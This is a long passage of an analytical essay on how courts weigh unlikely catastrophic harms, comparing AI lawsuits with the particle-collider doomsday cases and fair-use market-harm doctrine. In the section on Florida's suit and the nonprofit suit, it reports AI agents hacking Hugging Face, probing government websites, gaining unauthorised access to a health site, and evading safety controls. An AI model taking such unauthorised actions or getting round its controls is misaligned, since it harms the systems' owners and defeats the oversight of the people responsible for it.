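*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. *Hp* is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge wrongly grants it. Posner compared the formula to Learned Hand's negligence test and said he was clarifying the existing law, not replacing it. He and one colleague upheld the order. The third judge, Luther Swygert, objected that numbers would give a false precision to a decision that depends on judgement.

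The inequality has the same form as the general rule for choosing between false alarms and missed harms, but here *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, not the chance that the harm will occur. A plaintiff who is certain to suffer a terrible harm still has a *P* of zero if the defendant is breaking no law. The chance of the harm is part of *Hp*. If *q* is the probability that a harm of size *H* will occur before the trial ends unless the judge intervenes, then *Hp* = *q* × *H*.

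Suppose a company wants to refill the reservoir behind an old dam. Downstream residents sue, arguing that the law requires an inspection first, and they have a 60% chance of winning. There is a 5% chance that the dam will fail before trial, causing irreparable harm that the judge values at $400 million. Waiting would cost the company $10 million that it could never recover.

- The residents' expected harm, *Hp*, is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million.
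- A refusal has an expected cost of 0.6 × $20 million = $12 million.
- An injunction has an expected cost of 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million.

With these figures, the formula favours an injunction whenever the chance of failure is above about 1.7%, so a judge applying it should stop the company. The residents would probably lose under *Winter*, because a 5% chance of harm does not make harm likely in any ordinary sense. If "likely" means more than 50%, the *Winter* threshold is 30 times the formula's.

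A judge could narrow the gap by treating exposure to the risk as the harm. Stephen Breyer took a similar approach as an appeals judge in 1989, when he wrote that an agency that acts without studying the environmental effects creates an added risk, which can count as harm for an injunction. Residents below a dam might likewise argue that they are certain to live in danger until the trial. But if judges accepted that argument for every risk, they would in effect bring back the "possibility" test.

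There is also a good argument for keeping a minimum probability, because without one the formula favours plaintiffs with almost no case when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of winning, and the activity it challenges has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage before trial. The expected cost of refusing an injunction is $1 billion, so a judge who followed the formula would grant one that cost the defendant up to about that much. Anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could then stop a business with a claim that would fail 99 times out of 100. The weakness of *Winter* is that it sets the same minimum for a modest loss as for a catastrophe.

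Between these extremes, a court may take a low-probability harm seriously and still refuse to act, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011). Five states wanted to close shipping locks near Chicago to keep invasive carp out of Lake Michigan. The appeals judges thought the trial judge had underestimated the danger. They found a "non-trivial chance" of a damaging invasion and had little doubt that it would be irreparable. But they refused to close the locks because government agencies were already working on the problem, and closure would have been expensive while reducing the risk only slightly. *Hp* in the formula should therefore include only the harm that the injunction would prevent.

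### Injunctions against AI companies

In most AI cases so far, plaintiffs have predicted commercial losses. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for training them on song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep safeguards against reproducing the lyrics, but the publishers also wanted the court to stop it from training future models on them. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for northern California refused to do so.

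The publishers predicted damage to their reputation and to the emerging market in which AI companies pay for training material. Lee held that they had not shown irreparable harm. They were in effect asking her to define that market before any court had settled whether AI companies needed licences, and money could compensate them for lost licence fees. She also found the request too broad because it covered an uncertain number of songs beyond the roughly 500 named in the lawsuit. Because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, she did not need to decide whether the training was legal.

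Another judge in the same district accepted that the harm would be irreparable but was unsure the plaintiff would win. Elon Musk wanted to stop OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a nonprofit, from becoming a for-profit business. In March 2025, Local News Matters reported, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed that using the public's money for such a conversion would cause "significant and irreparable harm". But she called the central question on the merits a "toss-up", refused the injunction and offered a fast trial on that claim instead. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a jury found after a three-week trial that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026. An injunction would have blocked the conversion for over a year before Musk lost.

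A San Francisco judge did intervene when the danger was specific and the order placed little burden on OpenAI. A woman said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, that the chatbot had fed his delusions, and that she was in immediate danger after his release from a mental health facility. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing. *Hd* was close to zero because OpenAI had already suspended the account. The judge had to predict the behavior of one man who had allegedly done this before, and little about AI in general.

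### Asking a court to prevent a catastrophe

In autumn 2026, plaintiffs began asking courts to halt the development of frontier AI. Florida had sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In September the state requested a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep children off ChatGPT. In its motion, the state used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against the company, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

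Florida relied heavily on past incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state's motion described OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, tried to break into US government websites and gained unauthorised access to an Australian health site. The motion also cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI responded that rules should apply to the whole industry. It had also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause would make an injunction less of a burden on OpenAI, but also less urgent.

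On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want an order that would forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their most advanced systems on the day of the lawsuit, and would bar AI systems from researching more capable AI on their own (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The groups argue that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair under California's Unfair Competition Law and creates a public nuisance.

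Neither court had ruled by mid-November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Florida's motion was still pending. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had yet responded to the nonprofits. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values.

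State courts are a sensible choice for these plaintiffs. *Winter*, *Starbucks* and Article III do not bind state judges who apply state law. Some Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a public authority sues to enforce a law that protects the public. California judges use a sliding scale, on which a stronger showing on either the merits or the harm can make up for a weaker showing on the other. But the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property.

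Both values in Posner's formula are hard to estimate here. *P* depends on whether a judge will extend general laws about unfair business and public nuisance to the development of a technology that no statute forbids. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases its case for the harm partly on statements by the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

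That figure covers the whole future and every developer, while *q* covers only the period before trial and the harm that this order could prevent. If the 25% were spread evenly over 20 years, the risk during a two-year wait for trial would be 2.5%, and lower still after excluding the risk from rival developers whom the order would not reach. This is a crude calculation from one person's guess, but even someone who accepts Amodei's estimate would struggle to call catastrophe before trial "likely". A 2.5% chance of a disaster on that scale would still easily satisfy the formula.

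The plaintiffs could more easily show that smaller harms are likely. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible but the claims about extinction speculative, and criticises the complaint for treating incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. A judge who agreed could find that more unauthorised hacking is likely and order the companies to restrict their agents' access to the internet. A freeze on all development would be much harder to justify on that evidence, because it would be far broader than the harm the plaintiffs had proved.

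### Protesters who plead necessity

Protesters have tried to raise the same danger as a defence. On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. One protester, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence of the risk, but that the subpoena was quashed before the trial.

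The jury convicted her of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. She received a 14-day jail sentence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. But juries do not give reasons, and the verdict does not show whether the judge had let them consider necessity. Nor does it establish that AI is safe or that a catastrophe is too remote to count.

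The necessity defence would have been difficult even with strong evidence of the danger. In California, defendants who plead necessity must prove that they acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. A court can usually point to alternatives such as lobbying, lawful protest or a lawsuit. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit went further and ruled out the defence for people who break an ordinary law, such as one against obstruction, to protest about something else. The defendants had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador, and the judges reasoned that the disruption could not by itself prevent the harm. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but the same objection applies to chaining a door, which delays AI research by a few hours at most.

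### Harm during the wait, and halts that prove mistaken

A preliminary ruling may be the only one that matters. The Navy's exercises were due to end about two months after the justices ruled in *Winter*, so a later victory for NRDC could not have protected the whales from them. An AI developer might publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, while a case is pending. Once people have copied them, no court can get them all back. Small risks also add up if judges refuse every injunction against an unlikely harm. If they allow ten activities that each carry an independent 5% risk of disaster, there is about a 40% chance of at least one disaster.

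Halts can also cause losses, and courts may be slow to lift them. In 2007, a federal judge stopped farmers from planting more of the genetically modified alfalfa at issue in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* until the Department of Agriculture completed an environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the ban went too far, because the judge had also prevented the department from allowing limited planting under safeguards. The ban lasted nearly four years, until the department finished its study and approved the crop again in early 2011.

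Federal courts normally require a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. This works for a dispute over surgical staplers, but a long halt could cost a frontier AI company billions of dollars, and no nonprofit plaintiff could guarantee that much. If the judge required a bond that large, the nonprofit could not get its injunction even with a strong case. With only a token bond, the company would bear nearly all the cost of a mistaken injunction.

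Judges can limit both dangers by issuing more limited orders and deciding cases sooner. Gonzalez Rogers offered a fast trial, and Kahn issued a three-week order. A judge asked to freeze AI development could instead require a developer to give notice before releasing a model, or to keep the model's weights private until an early hearing. Such an order would burden the developer much less than a freeze, so weaker evidence could justify it, at least under Posner's formula.

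## What did courts do with the claim that a collider could destroy the Earth?

Opponents of two particle colliders asked judges to prevent a global catastrophe before the people now suing AI companies did. From around 2000, they went to court in the United States and Europe, arguing that the machines might destroy the Earth. A collider smashes particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. The two machines were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and the far more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which belongs to CERN, the European organisation for particle physics. No court decided whether either machine was dangerous.

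### Strangelets and black holes

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson traces the dispute to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American*, in which a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Some people feared that a strangelet would convert everything it touched until the Earth became a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek thought such a disaster was "not plausible".

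Two groups of physicists then studied the danger. Both pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. Three CERN theorists concluded that it was safe to run the Brookhaven machine for 500 million years. A panel appointed by Brookhaven, which included Wilczek, calculated under one set of assumptions that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin.

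The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent later found serious mistakes in both papers. The CERN theorists had shown only that destruction was unlikely early in the 500 million years, and their figures allowed for a high probability of destruction by the end. After hearing from Kent, the Brookhaven panel lowered its limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits, so the true risk could have been far smaller, but few people outside physics would have been comfortable with 1 in 5,000.

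Physicists also changed their argument about black holes twice:

- In 1999, the Brookhaven panel said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make one. Two years later, theorists showed that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second.
- In 2003, a CERN panel said that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. The next year William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, and a colleague wrote that whether real black holes evaporate was still "an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.
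- In 2008, Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN assumed that the black holes would not evaporate and calculated how fast they could grow. In some versions of the theory it would take billions of years for one to threaten the Earth, but in a universe with five dimensions it might take only 300,000.

Giddings and Mangano could not rule out the faster versions from the Earth's survival alone, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the planet, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might stay. They therefore looked at white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. If black holes of this kind were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago. The two physicists found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field, and concluded that there was "no risk of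 any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group restated this as "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the group's work "proof".

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that black holes might not behave as Giddings and Mangano had assumed, or might be small enough to pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection, and the physicists whose model Plaga had used to make it published a paper arguing that the LHC was safe. When Johnson was writing, nobody at CERN had answered the second objection.

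The LHC has been colliding particles since late 2009 without apparent harm. This doesn't refute the critics, because a black hole that needs 300,000 years to grow would not be noticeable yet. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence of safety than the LHC's record.

### Why every lawsuit failed

In the Brookhaven case, the government reportedly relied on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent (Arvidsson, *Safeguarding the Far Future*, 2023). The collider started up in 2000.

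In March 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho, who had no lawyer, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN in a federal court in Hawaii. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, they asked for an order stopping the LHC until the government had met its duty to study the environmental effects. That duty applies only to a "major Federal action", and Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the United States had paid for only a limited part of the LHC and did not control it. She also held that Europe's precautionary principle, which the plaintiffs had relied on, did not bind the United States. She wrote that "This extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists", and she thought it belonged in politics.

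In 2010, the Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal because he lacked standing. Arvidsson reports that the court gave three grounds: Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and no credible threat of harm, the missing environmental study would not be the cause of a disaster, and an American order could not stop CERN. The first ground came close to a judgement about the danger, but the judges did not examine the physics. The other two would have defeated Wagner even if his evidence had been excellent. If he had won, the law he relied on would have required only a study, after which the work could have gone on.

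Three attempts in Europe also failed:

- A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN's treaty with Switzerland makes it immune from lawsuits there.
- A plaintiff in Germany wanted the government to use its vote at CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. The lower courts refused, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint because the plaintiff had not coherently explained how the damage could occur. The judges added that the size of the alleged harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not remove the need for an explanation.
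- The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.

Most of these rulings were legally correct. Together, however, they meant that American courts could not control the LHC and courts in the country where CERN is based could not hear a case against it. Johnson objects that if judges always find a way to avoid deciding such cases, no court will ever review scientists' decisions about the safety of their own experiments.

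### What would a judge have done with the evidence?

Johnson then imagines a judge deciding whether the LHC is too dangerous to run. He thinks American courts have the power to stop an activity purely because it is unsafe. His main precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), in which a mining company was removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a train and refused an injunction. The appeals judges reversed him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Taken literally, this would also forbid the railway, since trains sometimes kill people, but the case shows that a court may act to prevent a deadly accident even when the accident is unlikely.

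A preliminary injunction would still be difficult. The more lenient version of the sliding scale gives too much weight to the size of the loss. Losing the Earth outweighs any delay to physics, so the decision would depend on whether the plaintiff had raised "serious questions", and a judge might have ten days to decide that from a paper that many physicists could not follow. *Winter* gives the size of the loss almost no weight, because it requires irreparable harm to be likely, and the plaintiff would lose however enormous the harm was.

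Judges normally turn to experts for help, but Johnson doubts that the *Daubert* factors would separate the good experts from the bad:

- **Testing.** The critics could prove their theory only by destroying the planet, and a year of safe operation would not show that the next year was safe.
- **Peer review.** A leading journal had published Giddings and Mangano, while Plaga had only posted his paper online. But other physicists had read and criticised both.
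- **General acceptance.** Particle physicists overwhelmingly agreed with CERN. However, the plaintiffs' complaint was precisely that particle physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

He overstates his point about testing, because astronomers could check the white dwarf argument without running the collider. If the feared black holes were possible, those stars should not exist. His point about general acceptance is stronger. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, and every major paper on the safety of the two colliders had at least one author with a connection to the laboratory concerned or to a similar experiment. Physicists would die in a disaster along with everyone else, so they had no reason to accept a large risk. But they might accept a larger risk than the public would, because they stood to gain much more from the results.

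### When the loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis does no better. Judge Richard Posner applied it to the Brookhaven collider in a 2004 book. He valued the benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion, a net gain of $400 million before counting the risk of catastrophe. He put that risk at 1 in 10 million per year, or about 1 in a million over ten years, and the cost of human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, more than the net gain, so by these estimates the collider was not worth running.

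Johnson shows how fragile Posner's calculation is. Posner admitted that he had chosen his figure for the benefits arbitrarily, and he valued each life lost to extinction at just $50,000 because he reasoned that people pay little to avoid very small risks. Johnson replies that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. For four of the costs of extinction that Johnson discusses, the table shows the probability of extinction above which the collider is not worth running, given Posner's gain of $400 million.

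| How extinction is valued | Total loss | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 per life, adjusted as Posner did | $180 trillion | 1 in 450,000 |
| $50,000 per life (Posner) | $500 trillion | 1 in 1.25 million |
| $5 million per life, counting only people alive now | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 75 million |
| $129,000 per year of life, for 6 billion people over 5 billion years | $3.9 septillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

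The highest threshold is about 20 billion times the lowest, and a judge cannot choose among the rows using physical evidence. The choice depends mostly on how much weight the judge gives to future generations.

If destroying the Earth counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss can depend on how one reads a phrase. Johnson points out that one could reasonably translate "no risk of any significance" as a probability of either zero or one in a trillion, which makes the expected loss either zero or infinite. CERN could also have claimed an infinite loss from not running the LHC, since Hawking called it "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out".

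Putting a finite value on the Earth's destruction is hardly more useful than putting an infinite one on it if the resulting threshold is 1 in 10 quadrillion. With stakes this high, the practical question is how far to trust the argument that the risk is tiny.

### A tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, philosophers then at Oxford, turned that question into a formula, which Johnson adopts. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving the chance if their argument is sound. The full probability also includes the possibility that it isn't:

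P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which makes the total risk about 100 times what the physicists calculated. More precise calculations would barely change the total. Mangano once gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for one step of the argument from white dwarfs, but even if that were the calculated risk of disaster, the total in this example would still be about 1 in 10 million.

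Serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites estimates that as many as 1 in 100 life-science articles may deserve retraction and that about 1 in 10 articles in two elite journals contain statistical errors. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left one reaction out of their model, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2007, an LHC magnet unit blew apart in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews had missed.

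The formula depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. That chance may be extremely small, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Johnson treats the error rate as a rough ceiling on the risk, but the risk would reach that ceiling only if disaster were certain whenever the argument was flawed.

Johnson also pays too little attention to the value of having several arguments. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. He lists evaporation as a safety argument that CERN abandoned, but Unruh had questioned it without refuting it. The LHC could destroy the Earth only if hidden dimensions existed, black holes failed to evaporate, and the white dwarf argument was wrong. The case for safety was therefore stronger than its weakest part, unless one mistake undermined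 all of it.

### Judging the scientists instead of the science

Because judges can't check the physics, Johnson would have them examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. He suggests four lines of questioning:

1. Could the underlying theory be wrong? A judge should trust it less if it is new or changing quickly.
2. Could the work contain mistakes? A long argument with many assumptions offers more chances for error, and so does reliance on a few observations. Five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper.
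3. Could the group be fooling itself? Warning signs include contempt for critics, pressure to agree and a tight schedule. One senior CERN physicist called the LHC's opponents "nuts".
4. Do the people vouching for safety stand to gain? All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its own theory division.

A court could pursue these questions by demanding internal documents and questioning witnesses under oath. Johnson later added that courts could check whether experts apply the same standards outside their own field. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest, but she trusted physicists about the LHC. This check is weak, since Randall could answer that physicists had much better evidence than bankers did.

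The four questions are good at raising suspicion but poor at telling a sound safety case from a bad one. A judge would have given similar marks to the faulty Brookhaven papers and the much more careful 2008 paper, because all of them relied on recent theory, came from a close-knit community and had authors with something at stake. Almost any experiment at the frontier of science would do badly on these questions. Johnson's own preliminary assessment "looks unpromising for CERN", although he thinks the odds of disaster are slim and does not say that a court should have stopped the LHC.

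An outsider exposed the Brookhaven mistakes by checking the reasoning. Kent's main point was about probability, and a judge could have followed it with a statistician's help. Judges might therefore learn more by asking whether capable people with no stake have tried to break the argument, whether its defenders have answered specific objections, and whether it would still hold if any one part failed. CERN would have had a mixed result on these questions. Its case had several independent parts, but CERN had not answered one of Plaga's objections, and its public claims became stronger than those in the underlying paper.

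Johnson's questions could also lead courts to take almost any alarming theory seriously, because they focus on the people who say an experiment is safe. He recognizes the danger that objectors could halt any research too complicated for a layperson to understand, but the remedy is to question the critics just as closely. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that the LHC might end the world in about five years. Two journals rejected his work, and a gravity specialist whom CERN consulted found it inconsistent.

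A judge also needs a minimum requirement like the one in the German case, that someone explain step by step how the harm could happen, using theories that scientists take seriously. The black hole scenario would meet this requirement, because Giddings himself had predicted that the LHC might make black holes. One physicist joked that quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance of the collider producing dragons, but that scenario would fail because the same could be said of any machine.

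Doubts about a safety assessment are a better reason to improve it than to ban the experiment. Arvidsson builds on Johnson's questions to propose a legal test of whether an assessment is reliable enough. The test would not require a court to estimate the probability of disaster or choose between scientific theories. If an assessment failed, the court would not automatically have to ban the experiment. It could instead order the kind of review that the physicist Francesco Calogero recommended in 2000, in which one team assesses the danger as objectively as possible and another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. This would cost far less than stopping the LHC.

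### How far the comparison with AI goes

Johnson named artificial intelligence among the technologies that might produce the next doomsday case. The stakes are similar, and many of the people best able to assess a frontier model work for the company that built it. But their bias is harder to predict than the physicists' was. Some leaders of AI companies have warned of catastrophe, whereas no particle physicist publicly called the LHC unsafe, so a judge can't assume that AI insiders will always play down the risk.

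The evidence differs more between the collider and AI cases. CERN's safety group estimated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. AI developers have no comparable evidence of safety, because nature has never produced anything like a frontier model. But the LHC's critics had no observations of the danger, while people suing AI companies can cite laboratory tests and real incidents, such as the hacking described in Florida's motion against OpenAI. A judge would have to decide how much these tests and incidents reveal about the risk of a far larger disaster, but would not have to rely on theory alone.

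A safety case for AI would also go out of date sooner. The laws of physics either allow a collider to make a dangerous black hole or they don't, so one good argument could settle the matter for every collision at the same energy. The danger from AI depends on what each new model can do and how people use it, so a convincing case for one model may not apply to the next.

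## How do copyright courts judge losses a market has not yet suffered?

The collider lawsuits all failed on grounds that didn't require a judge to predict what the machines would do. Copyright judges make predictions more often. When someone copies a work without permission and claims fair use, an American court has to consider the effect on the "potential market" for the work, including sales not yet lost. The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* failed to get an injunction partly because no court had settled whether AI companies need licences, which depends largely on the predicted effect on the market.

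Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement. It allows a critic, for example, to quote a novel without paying the novelist. Under the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The first factor is more likely to favour the user if the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The fourth factor is usually the most important, because copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and copies that replace the original in the market weaken that reason.

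### Video recorders, a president's memoirs and a rap parody

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people were using it to tape television programmes and watch them later. The studios admitted this had not harmed them so far, but predicted it would shrink the audiences for live broadcasts, reruns and cinema showings. The Supreme Court agreed that copyright owners did not have to show that they had already been harmed, but for noncommercial copying such as home taping, they had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that "some meaningful likelihood of future harm exists". The justices ruled, five to four, that the studios had not proved this.

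Under this standard, the owner has to show it is more likely than not that a "meaningful" likelihood of harm exists, but that likelihood could itself be far below 50%. Page's example of the $1,000 precaution had the same structure, but the justices gave no figure for "meaningful".

Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that when a use produces nothing new, the copyright owner should need only show a potential for harm, since the effects of a new technology may be impossible to prove. The studios' fears turned out to be exaggerated. Within a few years, Hollywood was earning more from video cassettes than from cinema tickets, although that money came from selling and renting films, not from the home taping the studios had complained about.

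*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) involved a loss that had already happened. *The Nation* magazine obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed some of the most newsworthy passages. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for the right to publish an extract first, then withheld the remaining $12,500. The justices could have relied on that loss alone, but they added that a copyright owner need only show that if the use "should become widespread", it would damage the potential market for the work.

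This rule removes a difficult step from the forecast, because the judge assumes that other people will copy the work and the owner doesn't have to show it. Judges did the opposite in the standing cases, where Lyons had to show that the police would choke him in particular and Public Citizen could not add up 130,000 small risks. Adding up the losses makes sense in copyright, since one photocopy costs a publisher almost nothing and a million might put it out of business. But the predicted loss then depends on how broadly the judge describes the conduct, because photocopying by everyone would have a very different effect from photocopying by students.

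*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" that the rap group 2 Live Crew recorded after the song's publisher refused permission. An appeals court presumed that the parody harmed the market because the group was selling it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this presumption for anything beyond "mere duplication". It also held that copyright law recognizes market harm only when the new work substitutes for the original or its adaptations, so a parody that destroys demand for a song by ridiculing it causes no legal harm. But 2 Live Crew's record might have reduced demand for ordinary rap versions of the song, and neither side had offered any evidence about that. The justices ruled that 2 Live Crew could not win without a trial because this evidence was missing, and they sent the case back.

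### Who loses when the evidence is missing?

*Campbell* treated fair use as an affirmative defence, which the user normally has to prove. This is a change from *Sony*, where the studios had to show harm from noncommercial copying. Some lawyers still think the copyright owner should bear the burden of proof, because the Copyright Act provides that a fair use "is not an infringement". It is also hard for a user to prove that a market will never suffer.

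Judges have responded with compromises, and Judge Vince Chhabria collected several of them in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). One appeals court has suggested that the owner may have to identify the markets at risk but not prove harm to them. According to a leading treatise, the user has to prove the defence as a whole but not each factor separately, and should win the fourth factor if they offer evidence of no harm and the owner offers no empirical evidence in reply.

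Courts also ask for less evidence when the harm is obvious. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a website lent complete digital copies of books for free. An expert testified that this had not harmed the publishers, and they had no sales data showing otherwise. The judges still found it "self-evident" that the practice would cause harm if it became widespread.

Other courts have been less willing to assume harm, even from exact copies. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit considered a website that had spent 15 years posting technical standards that governments had made part of the law. The organisations that wrote the standards had no economic analysis showing that they had lost money, and the judges upheld the posting as fair use. In April 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, found that a similar site's posting of building codes was probably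 fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that decision to the copyright owner's failure to prove that the site had taken over its market.

### Three predictions about Llama

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama language models on them. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million. It stopped seeking licences after confirming that one pirate library contained most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed to it.

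In June 2025, Chhabria, a federal judge in northern California, granted Meta summary judgment on its fair use defence, deciding the issue without a trial because the authors' evidence left nothing for a jury to resolve. He found the training highly transformative, so the authors could win only by doing very well on the fourth factor. He considered three ways training might damage the market for a book.

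One possible harm was that people would get the books from Llama for free. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to extract memorised text, and no version of Llama produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got that much from the most susceptible version in 60% of her tests, but agreed that it could not reproduce a significant percentage of any book. In an earlier case, an appeals court had allowed a Google search tool even though users could piece together up to 16% of a book from it.

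The authors relied mainly on a second theory, that unlicensed training deprived them of licensing fees they could have charged. None of them had ever licensed a book for training or received an offer to do so. Chhabria thought it did not matter whether a market for training licenses existed, because authors have no legal right to fees for a transformative use.

The third theory was market dilution, the idea that a model can flood the market with works that don't copy anyone's text but compete with the books it was trained on. Chhabria thought this argument would often win. He doubted that AI-written novels would reduce Agatha Christie's sales much, but thought they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected news articles and gardening guides to be more vulnerable than most novels, because readers care less about who wrote them.

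But the authors had barely made this argument. They did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment, and their only support was a short discussion in an expert's report, which cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert, meanwhile, had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period shortly after Meta released Llama 3. Chhabria identified four things that the authors had failed to show:

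1. whether Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books or soon would
2. whether the AI-written books on Amazon competed with theirs, since a cheap romance may take no readers from Silverman's memoir
3. how many sales this competition would cost them
4. how much worse their losses would be than in a world where developers could not copy their books

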